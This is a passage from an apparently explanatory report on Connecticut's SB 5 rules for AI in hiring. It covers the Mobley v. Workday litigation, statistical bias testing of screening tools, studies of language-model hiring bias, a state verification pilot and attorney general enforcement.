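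In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected Workday's argument that the statutes did not apply to it because it was only a software vendor. Federal law defines an employer to include "any agent" of one, and she held that a company becomes an agent when employers hand it a job that they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers did this. He claimed that the software recommended some applicants and rejected others, and did more than apply each employer's criteria mechanically. Lin said a spreadsheet's maker would not be an agent if an employer used the spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and remove everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet would take no part in deciding whom to hire.

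Lin dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday was an employment agency, because he found the jobs himself and Workday did not recruit him. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, since knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. His California-law claim that Workday aided discrimination failed because he had not identified an employer that discriminated or explained how Workday knew about the discrimination. A Connecticut complaint against a supplier under subdivision (5) could fail for the same reason.

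Judge Lin let the disparate impact claims proceed. She found that Mobley's more than 100 rejections across many industries, some in the middle of the night, made it plausible that the software was responsible. At that stage she had to treat his allegations as true, so she did not decide whether Workday's tools discriminate.

### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action, a group lawsuit that people must choose to join. Four other plaintiffs over 40 had described submitting hundreds of applications and getting almost no interviews. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) opened the group to people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 24, 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". A person qualifies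 only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application and did not recommend hiring them. The employer must also have received that result, unless the software rejected the person automatically.

Workday objected that 1.1 billion applications had been rejected on its platform in that period, and that notices might invite hundreds of millions of claims. Lin replied that widespread discrimination, if it happened, was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. She also addressed the argument that Workday makes no recommendations. One of its tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and reports a match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". In her view, a "low" result could count as denying a recommendation even if a person made the final choice.

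The judge applied a lenient test at this stage, mainly whether the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged a common policy. Workday could ask her to break up the group once both sides had gathered evidence. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Workday’s Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims* (2025) reports that in July 2025 she let the group include people screened by HiredScore, a product Workday bought after Mobley sued.

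New plaintiffs have since added claims of sex discrimination and claims under California law. On June 22, 2026, the court let the California claims proceed because Workday allegedly runs its screening tools from its headquarters in California, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Under California law, an agent is directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not the employer is liable. In July, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal the question of whether job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age statute, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

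By November 2026 more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim, and the plaintiffs were also seeking nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability discrimination. On November 10 Workday asked Lin to reject the proposed classes and break up the collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes its arguments. Workday says that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined, that two companies built the three disputed features, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. According to Workday, the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. It also says the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyze age, because the data contained no ages.

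Those are one side's arguments, and Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. The comparison between employers could seriously hurt the plaintiffs' case if it holds up, because people who get the same results with and without the software will struggle to show that the software caused them. But it is weaker than it sounds, because most job applications end in rejection. Individual accounts of rejection would look alike even if the software considerably lowered older applicants' chances, so only a comparison of success rates could settle the question.

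For Connecticut, *Mobley* is most useful as a guide to proof. Its agency theory may not apply there because it depends on a federal definition of "employer" that includes agents. Section 13 instead refers to a practice "for an employer" that the employer or its agent carries out. A Connecticut applicant also needs the theory less, because he can file against the employer that rejected him.

### How a notice could help a complainant

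Someone who had received a proper pre-decision notice would have less trouble with two of the problems in *Mobley*. First, the court dismissed the original complaint partly because it did not make clear "what or whose specific use of the tools" was discriminatory, according to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024). Second, Workday now argues that thousands of people can't show its AI ever scored them.

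A Connecticut notice would show whose tool was involved and what it assessed, which helps identify the specific practice that a disparate impact claim must challenge. The sentence in the accounting firm's model notice about rejecting everyone below the top 40 also links the score to the outcome. Schwartz advises employers to check that the data sources listed in their notices do not inadvertently signal protected traits or stand-ins for them. Employers would do better to check the software itself for this before they write the notice.

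Section 12 bars private lawsuits for violations of the notice rules, but it does not stop a person from using a notice as evidence in a lawsuit over discrimination. A missing notice is less useful as evidence. The complainant could argue that the employer had something to hide, but the employer may equally have misunderstood the Act, and failing to send a notice does not show that the decision was biased.

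The notice is limited as evidence because it may state that the firm uses SampleRank for some jobs without showing that SampleRank ranked this applicant. It is most useful early, when he has 300 days to decide whether he has enough evidence to file.

### Whether the Act will bring more litigation

CBIA's *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* (2026) warned that employers could face "increased litigation risk" even from widely used human resources software. The association said the no-defense rule expands liability and could "unintentionally penalize employers for using common, lawful tools". It also feared that employers would stop using technology designed to reduce bias. It claimed credit for helping to secure limits on the bill, including having the attorney general enforce the notice rules instead of allowing private lawsuits.

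The claim about liability is mostly wrong if "the software decided" was never a defense. Using a covered tool is still legal, and a complainant still has to prove discrimination. Senator Maroney said the bill draws largely on existing law, and that description fits sections 13 and 14 especially well. An employer whose software reduces bias should have test results to show the Commission.

CBIA has a stronger case when it predicts more complaints, although the notices are more likely to cause them than the no-defense sentence is. From October 2027, many rejected applicants will learn that software ranked them, and some will file complaints. Some of those complaints will expose discrimination that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, which is a benefit of the law. Others will fail after the employer has paid a lawyer to respond. CBIA does not estimate how many complaints of either kind there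 would be.

The burden will be hardest on small employers. For example, a six-person restaurant that relies on a job board's ranking may have to defend that ranking against a discrimination complaint without any of the supplier's test results.

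## Bias testing, which the law encourages but does not require

To test a hiring tool for bias, an employer usually compares how often the tool passes members of different groups, or changes a detail such as the name on a résumé and checks whether the result changes. SB 5 does not define anti-bias testing or prescribe a method, but employers can use its criteria for weighing such evidence as a guide: the quality, efficacy, recency and scope of the testing, its results, and the employer's response to them. An employer that tested its software once, four years ago, and never acted on the results would do badly on several of these criteria.

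### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who pass. If a résumé filter passes 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, the selection rates are 30 percent and 20 percent. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. For women in this example, it is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67.

Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of a disparity that federal agencies call adverse impact. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the agencies adopted in 1978. The guidelines treat a procedure with adverse impact as discrimination unless the employer justifies it (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016). SB 5's testing provision does not mention the rule, but most testers start with it, and New York City's audit law also uses impact ratios.

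A low ratio can be a matter of luck, so testers also check statistical significance. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, use this standard formula:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. If z is 1.96 or more, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than about 5 percent of the time.

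In the example, 50 of 200 people pass, so p is 0.25. The formula's denominator is √(0.25 × 0.75 × 0.02), or 0.061, and z is 0.10 ÷ 0.061, or about 1.6. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, z is about 5.2.

| | 100 men and 100 women | 1,000 men and 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| Men who pass | 30 | 300 |
| Women who pass | 20 | 200 |
| Impact ratio | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| z | 1.6 | 5.2 |
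| Probability of a gap this large by chance | About 10% | Less than one in a million |

In the smaller test, the gap in selection rates fails the four-fifths rule but is not statistically significant. A sample of 200 applicants is too small to tell whether the filter is fair. At these rates, the gap would become significant with about 145 people in each group.

Larger gaps can be statistically significant with fewer applicants. In the earlier example of the accounting firm, 4 of 100 applicants over 50 reached the top 40, compared with 36 of 300 younger ones. The impact ratio is 0.33 and z is 2.3, so the firm would have trouble attributing the gap to chance. At a very large employer, even a small gap can be significant. If the employer passes 30 percent of 10,000 men and 27 percent of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.9, above the four-fifths threshold, but z is 4.7. A complainant could still argue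 that the software disadvantages women, since the four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb.

Neither calculation accounts for who was qualified. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes the equal opportunity difference, which compares pass rates among qualified people only. Suppose 30 of the 100 men and 20 of the 100 women were qualified, and the filter passed 27 of those men and 18 of those women. It passed 90 percent of the qualified people in each group, so the difference is zero. This would help the employer explain the gap in overall rates, but only if the employer had a fair way of deciding who was qualified. If the employer used the filter's own criteria, the measure would hide any bias in them.

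### Federal agencies are abandoning the guidelines

In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal job discrimination statute. The department said in its announcement that the guidelines had pressured employers to engage in racial discrimination. In July the federal personnel office, OPM, removed references to the guidelines from its hiring rules. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October that the EEOC's proposal to rescind them had gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected that the rescission would take effect in January 2027.

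Connecticut employers still have reason to measure selection rates despite the federal opinion, because the state's Commission can consider those rates under state law. An employment lawyer quoted by SHRM, an association for human resources staff, called the opinion a significant shift in the federal government's position but not a change in the statute. Withdrawing the guidelines would mainly leave employers without an agreed federal standard for a good test.

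The Justice Department's objection is relevant to how an employer responds to a bad result on a bias test. An employer worried about its numbers might start choosing people by race to even them out, which would be unlawful in Connecticut too.

### What a small employer can learn

Suppose ten men and ten women apply in a year to the restaurant with six employees that hires through a job board, and the board ranks three of the men and two of the women near the top. The impact ratio is again 0.67, but z is only 0.5, and one more woman near the top would close the gap. The restaurant could combine several years of applications, but the job board will probably have changed its software over that time.

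The restaurant can learn more from matched résumés. The owner writes pairs of résumés that are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's, submits them to the tool, and counts the pairs in which only one résumé passes. If there are six such pairs, and the tool is equally likely to favor either name, all six would favor the same sex only about 3 percent of the time. So if the man's résumé passes in all six, chance is an unlikely explanation. The test takes an afternoon and needs no information about real applicants. If the job board doesn't let employers test its ranking, the restaurant can ask for the board's own results.

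However, testing with matched résumés can miss an important kind of bias. The screening program that lowers the score of everyone with a two-year employment gap would pass, because two matched résumés will both have the gap or both lack it, and the program will score them equally. It will still reject more women if more women have gaps. Comparing selection rates would reveal the disparity, so an employer with enough applicants should do both tests.

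The same method can help investigate a single rejection, which is the purpose of *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*. The accounting firm could rescore the rejected 58-year-old's résumé with a later graduation year and nothing else changed. If his score rose from 41 to 60, the original graduation year had lowered it, which would be a serious problem for the firm. If it stayed at 41, the graduation year was not the cause, though the points for recent experience might still disadvantage older applicants.

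### Why a good average is not enough

The scope criterion matters because suppliers often have one result for all their customers. Bommasani and colleagues show how misleading such a result can be. They obtained records of about 4.2 million applications, from 2018 to 2022, that went through software from pymetrics. This supplier uses online games to measure traits such as trust and willingness to take risks. For each client's job, pymetrics had at least 50 of the client's current employees play the games, then trained a model to recognize people who played like them. The company could not edit or veto the research.

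| Group | Selection rate across all positions |
|---|---|
| White | 58.3% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 56.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% |
| Black | 52.5% |

With all positions combined, every group easily passes the four-fifths rule, and the ratio for Black applicants is 0.90. But the combined results hide an adverse impact on Black applicants, meaning a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant gap, in 10.6 percent of the positions that could be checked individually. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

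This happened even though the games did not ask about race and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before clients used it. The study did not examine whether the games predicted good work, so it can't show whether employers could have justified the gaps. But it shows that an employer should ask for results for its own jobs. A supplier's statement that its product "passes the four-fifths rule" across all customers would be weak evidence in a complaint about one customer.

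An employer that tests for bias in every job can still miss some harm, because it sees only its own part of an applicant's record. Of the people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, 4 percent were recommended for rejection from all ten, more than chance would predict.

The scope of a bias test also includes the traits it covers. Employers and researchers usually test for bias by race and sex, but section 13 also covers age, disability and several other traits. A careful test for race and sex bias will do little to help an employer that faces an age complaint.

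### Combined groups

A tool can pass women and Black applicants at nearly the same rates as men and white applicants and still disadvantage Black women. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and the tool passes 30 white men, 40 white women, 40 Black men and 24 Black women. The pass rate is 35 percent for men and 32 percent for women, a ratio of 0.91. The rates are also 35 percent for white applicants and 32 percent for Black applicants. But Black women pass at 24 percent, compared with 40 percent for white women and Black men, which gives a ratio of 0.60 and a z-score of 2.4.

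Dividing applicants into more groups leaves fewer people in each and makes false alarms more likely. An employer that makes 20 comparisons with a perfectly fair tool can expect about one "significant" result by chance. Testers can require stronger evidence when they make many comparisons. When Bommasani and colleagues did this, the share of positions with an adverse impact on Black applicants fell from 17.6 percent to the 10.6 percent reported above.

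### Missing information about applicants

An employer can't calculate selection rates by race if it doesn't know its applicants' race. In the pymetrics records, only 40 percent of applicants reported their race, and only 772 of the 1,746 positions had enough data for a check on Black applicants. Those who did report it may also differ from those who did not. If applicants who expect discrimination are less likely to state their race, the results will not represent them well.

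Age data is even harder to collect in Connecticut, because section 13 generally bars employers from asking for age on an initial application. A separate, voluntary survey might avoid that restriction, as long as the employer keeps the answers away from recruiters and out of the software. Guessing race or sex from names is easier, but the errors can make a real gap between groups look smaller.

Employers may soon have less of the race and sex data used in bias testing. The EEOC (2026) proposed in July to end several reports on the race and sex of workforces, including the EEO-1 report that large private employers file each year. These reports cover employees but not rejected applicants, so they are not enough to test a hiring tool. But a company that no longer has to count its employees by race may also stop asking applicants about their race.

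### Testing before use and during use

An employer can run a new tool on last year's applications before it affects anyone. For each job, the employer compares selection rates across demographic groups and also tests matched résumés, which differ only in details that suggest a trait such as race or sex. This is the best time to find a problem because the employer can still change the settings or refuse to buy the product.

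Tests on old applications can miss bias, however, because a new job advertisement or a different group of applicants can change the results. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six language models that anyone can download and run. When job advertisements used assertive, stereotypically masculine wording, the models gave female candidates lower recommendation scores, with an effect size of 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means no overlap. Wording that hinted at excluding people lowered scores for non-white candidates much more, with effect sizes from 0.65 to 0.76.

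Those effects are probably larger than an employer would see with ordinary résumés, because the researchers explicitly labeled each candidate's group and found that the label was the main cause. Still, the study is a good reason for employers to test a tool with their own job advertisements.

Once the tool is in use, the employer should recalculate the rates at regular intervals and after every important update, since a test from March is weak evidence about a model that the supplier installed in June. Boudjalis (2026), in *Connecticut's New AI Law*, also recommends documented testing before and during use, though her firm, DCI Consulting, sells such services and so has an interest in the advice.

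### What recent studies find about language models

Newer language models have done better on bias tests than many critics of AI hiring would expect. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on about 6,000 real entry-level job postings in the United States. The test used 24,024 pairs of candidates per model. The candidates in each pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. For each candidate, the model answered "yes" or "no" to offering a telephone interview. A similar comparison of men and women used 48,048 pairs for each of 13 models.

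| Model | Race gap, in percentage points | Gender gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 in favor of white names | 1.92 in favor of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No significant gap | 5.80 in favor of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 in favor of Black names | 2.12 in favor of women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 in favor of Black names | 0.18 in favor of women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No significant gap | No significant gap |

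GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that favored white names or men. Its racial gap was larger than the 1.6-point gap found in an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 applications to large American companies. Every later model showed either no significant racial gap or a preference for Black names, which reached 3.01 points in one small Meta model. A preference for Black applicants or women is also discrimination, so an employer should not treat the reversal as a success. GPT-5.4-mini, which OpenAI released in March 2026, did best.

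Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, also found little or no bias linked to names. They gave four language models 210 résumés for 14 kinds of job, including work in law, medicine and education, and varied the names to suggest race, ethnicity or Indian caste. They also varied the qualifications and had 15 experts check that the stronger résumés were in fact stronger. Numerical scores generally reflected the differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail answers. When a model compared two résumés, its choice depended partly on which one came first.

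That last finding is relevant to what the Act calls quality. A tool that chooses between candidates by their order on the page may show no racial bias, but it is still a poor way to hire. Roy and colleagues also found that the models' stated reasons often did not match their decisions, so an employer can't test for bias just by reading the explanations that come with the scores.

Both studies test only whether a name changes the result. Real applications differ in many other ways, which can also lead software to treat men and women differently. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, the study of the Danish job portal Jobindex, compared lists of candidates from actual recruiting. Lists made by human recruiters were fairer by gender than lists from the AI system alone, and fairer still when recruiters deliberated more. This does not contradict the matched-résumé studies, because a system could ignore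 names entirely and still produce less balanced lists from real CVs.

AI can also improve the quality of hiring. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, ran two experiments with real openings for junior technology jobs. In the first, 1,108 candidates completed an AI interview. The researchers randomly assigned them either to recruiters who saw a report on the interview or to recruiters who saw only the résumé and an automated résumé score. A hiring manager then interviewed the shortlisted candidates without knowing which group of recruiters had chosen them. Of those chosen with the report, 46 percent passed the hiring manager's interview, compared with 29 percent of the others.

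The second experiment, with 34,493 applicants, found a similar advantage of 20 percentage points, but that estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. About three-quarters of the people invited to the AI interview in each experiment did not complete it. Two of the researchers work for micro1, which makes the interview software.

An employer that has to justify a disparity could cite such results to show that a tool serves a business need. The results would not show that the tool is free of bias, because the researchers measured how many shortlisted candidates passed, not whether the gains were equal across groups.

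These studies suggest that it is no longer safe to assume that a recent language model is obviously biased against Black or female names. They provide much less evidence about age and disability, and they do not test the criteria that a particular employer adds. An accounting firm that tells a fair model to reward recent experience may still disadvantage older people.

### Looking for a less discriminatory alternative

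An employer that finds a disparity can look for another version of the tool that works about as well but produces a smaller disparity. The federal guidelines have a section on such alternatives, and a complainant may propose one if the employer does not.

The accounting firm might start with the extra points SampleRank gives for accounting experience in the past five years. It changes the setting to ten years and ranks the same 400 applications again. Suppose the top 40 now includes 8 of the 100 applicants over 50 and 32 of the 300 younger ones. The impact ratio rises from 0.33 to 0.75, and z falls from 2.3 to 0.8. The ratio is still below four-fifths, but the remaining gap could easily be due to chance.

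The firm also has to check whether the candidates on the new list are as strong as those on the old one. Its accountants could review résumés from both lists without knowing which list each came from. If the new candidates are just as strong, the five-year setting is hard to defend. If they are clearly weaker, the firm has some evidence that it needs the original setting, though it should still try others. It could also have its recruiters read more than 40 applications.

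These changes apply the same rule to everyone. The firm can't add points for applicants from a group that did badly. Since 1991, federal law has banned employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cutoffs, because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

An employer takes less legal risk if it corrects its software before ranking real applicants than if it cancels a ranking because of its racial results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a promotion exam because white candidates had done better than Black candidates.

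### Whether an employer should test

Boudjalis calls testing a "mitigating factor", which is too favorable, because a complainant can use a bad result that the employer ignored. The Act also gives the employer no protected period to fix a problem it finds.

An earlier version of the bill would have put more pressure on employers that did not test for bias. A law firm's alert on Mondaq quotes wording that would have had the tribunal consider any evidence "or lack of evidence" of testing. The enacted text omits those words, so an employer that reads the alert as current law will overestimate the legal risk of not testing. SB 435 would have gone further by requiring audits.

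An employer willing to act on the results should usually test, because it can fix a problem before hundreds of applicants lose a chance at a job. It will also have records if an applicant complains. Employers that would not change anything have the strongest incentive not to test, and they are also the most likely to leave a biased tool in place.

Some employers will try to reduce the risk by having a lawyer order the test. Attorney-client privilege can keep the analysis confidential if its purpose is legal advice. But the privilege does not cover the underlying facts, such as how many older applicants the software rejected. A complainant who obtains records of those facts can have an expert repeat the analysis.

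The employer may also lose the privilege if it relies on the test. If the accounting firm runs three confidential tests and offers the Commission only the best one, the complainant can argue that the firm must disclose the other two because it can't use privileged material selectively. Courts often accept this argument, at least for material on the same subject. SB 5 has no special protection for test results, so an employer should decide at the start whether it wants a confidential assessment or evidence it can use later. One sensible arrangement is to run routine tests it is prepared to disclose and ask its lawyer separately what the results mean.

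Nixon Peabody (2026) recommends recording the method, results and any corrective action for tests that an employer may want to show a tribunal. The record should also identify the software version, the jobs, the number of applicants and the share whose race or sex was unknown. ArentFox Schiff's *Connecticut Takes Aim at AI in Employment Decisions With SB 5* advises employers to get the supplier's methods, results and timetable for fixing problems if the supplier did the testing.

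King and Ray suggest that independent audits may become the "gold standard for defensibility". An outside auditor has less reason than a supplier to find the product fair, although the auditor still depends on whoever pays for the audit. Independence also doesn't make up for a poor method. An auditor who checks only an average across all jobs could miss what Bommasani and colleagues found.

### The pilot for verifying AI models

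Section 33 of the Act creates a pilot program for independent verification, but it will do little to help an employer accused of discrimination. It directs the state's Department of Consumer Protection to approve up to five outside organizations that will check whether AI models meet standards for preventing harm, including personal injury, property damage and violations of data privacy. The section takes effect on July 1, 2027, and the pilot ends on June 30, 2030. The department must run the pilot "within available appropriations", so a lack of money could delay or limit it.

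An organization that wants to take part must apply to the department. It must name the risks it will check, propose an acceptable level for each, and explain how it will measure them. It must also describe its policies on conflicts of interest and what it will do if a model later falls below the standard. The organization must have procedures to reassess a verified model if a company makes a material change to it, such as using new training data or putting the model to a different use.

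The list of harms ends with "other harms", so an organization could propose to check for bias in hiring, but this would give an employer very little legal benefit. Under section 33, evidence of verification is admissible "solely" in a private lawsuit over personal injury or property damage caused by an AI model, and only for the risks the verification covered. A rejected applicant who complains of discrimination is normally seeking a job or lost pay, so the evidence would not be admissible. The Act also expressly bars it from enforcement cases brought by the attorney general and state agencies.

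Section 33 may conflict with section 13's rule on testing evidence. Suppose an approved organization compares selection rates for a résumé ranker and then verifies the underlying model. The employer could argue that section 33 excludes only the "evidence of verification or good standing", and that the comparison is still admissible under section 13. That argument is fairly strong, because otherwise an employer that joined the pilot would lose evidence it could have used if it had hired the same tester privately. To avoid the dispute, an employer should get a separate report on the bias test.

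Verifying a model may also be too general to answer a discrimination complaint. Roy and colleagues argue that an employer needs to assess the whole configured system, including its instructions and screening rules. A verified language model could still rank older accountants lower if the firm told it to reward recent experience.

The department must evaluate the pilot and recommend legislation by December 31, 2028. The University of Connecticut's Institute for Municipal and Regional Policy must report to legislators by January 31, 2029, and its report must also cover whether to continue, expand or change the program. Legislators could then allow verification as evidence in discrimination cases.

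## Enforcement by the attorney general and federal attempts to override state AI laws

An applicant who never receives the notices that SB 5 requires can complain to Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, but can't sue the employer over the omission. Section 12 makes any violation of sections 8 to 11 an unfair or deceptive trade practice and leaves enforcement "solely" to the attorney general. He can act against an employer that sends no notice, a supplier that refuses to provide information, or anyone who withholds a trade secret without saying so. Section 12 doesn't cover discrimination, and a rejected applicant can still take a discrimination complaint to the Connecticut Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities.

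People can normally sue under the Unfair Trade Practices Act if they suffered an "ascertainable loss of money or property". They can bring class actions and win punitive damages and attorney's fees, according to *2026 Legislative Session*, an advisory on the statute by the law firm Wiggin and Dana. Section 12 blocks such suits in three ways: it gives enforcement only to the attorney general, makes the section on private suits inapplicable, and states that nothing in the notice rules creates a right to sue. Before 2026, only four provisions worked this way. Legislators added eight that year, seven of them about technology. SB 435 would have let applicants, employees and their unions go to court, according to the Connecticut General Assembly (2026).

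The bar on private suits probably does little harm to individual applicants, because few could show that they lost money from a missing notice. But the possibility of even a weak class action might have made large employers more careful.

The attorney general only has to prove that an employer failed to give a required notice, not that the failure was unfair or deceptive in itself. He can ask the Superior Court to order the employer to send notices, and an employer that disobeys the order can owe up to $25,000 per violation. Any penalty goes to the state. The court can also make a business return money it gained through an unfair practice, though an employer seldom gains money from an applicant by leaving out a notice.

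### What 200 missed notices could cost

Section 12 leaves the penalty amount to the Unfair Trade Practices Act, which allows up to $5,000 for each willful violation. Recording Law's *CTDPA Compliance Checklist for Businesses (2026)* (2026) gives the same maximum for the state's privacy law, which relies on the same statute. A violation can be willful even if the business didn't know it was breaking the law, as long as it should have known. An employer that never read SB 5 could therefore owe the penalty. One that made a reasonable mistake about whether a score was a substantial factor would have a better defense.

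Suppose the accounting firm ranks 200 applications in November 2027 without notifying any of the applicants. If each missing notice is a separate willful violation, the maximum penalty is 200 × $5,000, or $1 million. If leaving the notice off the application form counts as a single willful violation, the maximum is $5,000. If a voice agent also interviewed and scored all 200 people without the interaction disclosure, counting each omission separately would give 400 violations and a maximum of $2 million.

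The text favors counting a separate violation for each applicant. Section 10 requires the employer to provide the notice "to such employee or applicant", so the firm owed 200 notices and sent none. The firm could answer that the penalty clause punishes a prohibited "method, act or practice", that one badly designed form is one practice, and that the legislature knew the question would arise and left it open. New York City's law on hiring software, by contrast, expressly treats each missed notice as a separate violation. A Connecticut court would probably count applicants and then set an amount well below the maximum for each.

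The Connecticut Office of the Attorney General's *CTDPA Enforcement Report 2025* (2026) lists past settlement payments by companies that suffered data breaches, including some that also notified residents too late.

| Company | Connecticut residents affected | Payment to the state | Payment per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni Healthcare | 330 | $105,000 | $318 |
| Fresenius | 9,483 | $116,085 | $12 |
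| WebTPA | 49,855 | $200,000 | $4 |
| PharMerica | 105,057 | $200,000 | $2 |

Omni is the closest comparison, because its payment reflected a notice that came more than 14 months after the attack. At the rate Omni paid, 200 missed hiring notices would cost about $64,000. That is probably too high for a first violation of SB 5, since the Omni breach exposed Social Security numbers. But two other companies that took years to tell a small number of residents about a breach paid $15,000 each, which would hurt a restaurant with six employees.

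### The optional 60-day cure notice

For violations on or before December 31, 2027, the attorney general may send a notice of violation before suing if he decides that the employer or supplier can fix the problem. The recipient then has 60 days to fix it. The duties in sections 8 to 11 begin on October 1, 2027, so the cure clause covers three months of violations. FordHarrison's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Transparency Requirements for Employers* gives the same window.

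The deadline applies to the date of the violation, so the cure notice and the repair can come later. If an employer fails to notify applicants on December 20, 2027, the attorney general could send a cure notice in March 2028, and the employer would have until May to fix the problem. For a violation on January 2, 2028, he can sue without first sending a cure notice. He could still send a warning letter first, but the law would not guarantee the employer that fixing the problem would end the matter.

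Under section 12, the attorney general "may" issue a cure notice, so Boudjalis is wrong to tell employers that he "must". The legislature has used stronger language when it wanted to. Under a privacy provision for minors, reproduced by Counsel Stack, the attorney general "shall" give written notice of a violation that he believes a company can cure. Wiggin and Dana read SB 5's clause as a sign that legislators expected enforcement to start collaboratively. That is a fair guess about their intentions, but it doesn't entitle an employer to a cure notice.

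Some violations may be impossible to cure. If a job is still open, the employer can correct a vague notice and send it to every applicant before choosing. Once it has hired someone, it can no longer notify the other applicants before the decision. It could offer to reconsider them, but that would mean little if the job has been filled. The attorney general might accept a promise to notify future applicants, although section 12 does not explain what counts as a cure.

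### The attorney general's guidance and resources

Tong's office published guidance in a press release on September 16, 2026. The Connecticut Office of the Attorney General's *Rights and Requirements Related to New and Updated Privacy Laws* (2026) covers several new statutes. Its two points on AI and employment are that employers must provide written notice when they use AI to make a decision that affects the terms, privileges or conditions of employment, and that they may not use AI to discriminate.

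The press release is little help to employers. Its two points leave out the six items in the notice, the interaction disclosure and the suppliers' duty. They refer to "AI", although the Act also covers simpler software. The release also gives October 1, 2026 as the start date for the new rights, a year before any employer has to send a notice. A model notice and some examples of a substantial factor would help employers, and the attorney general's office has until October 2027 to provide them.

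The office has had a separate Privacy Section longer than any other attorney general's office in the country. The section already advises on the Unfair Trade Practices Act and would be a natural choice to enforce SB 5's notice rules. The report on 2025 gives no staff numbers, but it shows that the section reviewed more than 1,830 data breach notifications that year and sent 63 warning letters about late ones. The section also received almost 70 new complaints under the privacy law and more than 60 about breaches. In 2027 it may also have to enforce SB 5's rules on hiring notices, companion chatbots and AI subscriptions.

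The privacy law took effect in July 2023, and the Connecticut Office of the Attorney General had issued "dozens" of cure notices by the time it published its *Updated Enforcement Report Pursuant to Connecticut Data Privacy Act*. One went to TicketNetwork, a ticket marketplace, in November 2023. The company's privacy notice was hard to read, omitted important rights and listed non-working methods for exercising rights. TicketNetwork had 60 days to fix these problems but took until December 2024, and it later paid $85,000 in the office's first settlement under the law.

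That history suggests that an employer that answers a cure notice promptly will probably pay nothing. It also suggests that the attorney general's office will send cure notices mainly for violations that are easy to fix. In children's privacy cases, the office sent only two violation notices in a year and relied more on requests for information, because many of the problems were complex and not easy to fix. An employer could easily correct a hiring notice that omits the software's trade name, so a cure notice would suit that violation, but a dispute over whether a ranking altered the outcome would require an investigation.

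Violations will be harder to find than they were under the privacy law. The attorney general's office has carried out five "sweeps" of privacy notices, which companies post publicly online. Under SB 5, an employer sends its notice to individual applicants and need not publish it. People who get no notice are also unlikely to know they have anything to complain about. The attorney general could respond to job advertisements to see what notices arrive, or ask a supplier for a list of its Connecticut customers and then ask each customer for its notice. His office already does similar checks on mobile apps, testing them to see where they send data.

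The office has also criticized breach letters for being vague, and it doubts that a link at the bottom of a web page is "obvious" enough for people who want to opt out of data sales. The privacy law requires such links to be clear and conspicuous. SB 5 sets the same standard for notices about companion chatbots but not for hiring notices. Still, the office would probably be skeptical of an employer that puts its hiring notice behind a footer link.

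### New York City's Local Law 144

The best evidence on whether employers follow rules like these comes from New York City, which began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024), an early study of the law, describes it as the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers that use certain hiring and promotion software must have an independent auditor check it every year for differences by sex, race and ethnicity, and must post a summary of the results on their websites. They must also tell candidates that they will use the software, which qualifications it assesses, and how to request an alternative process or an accommodation. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

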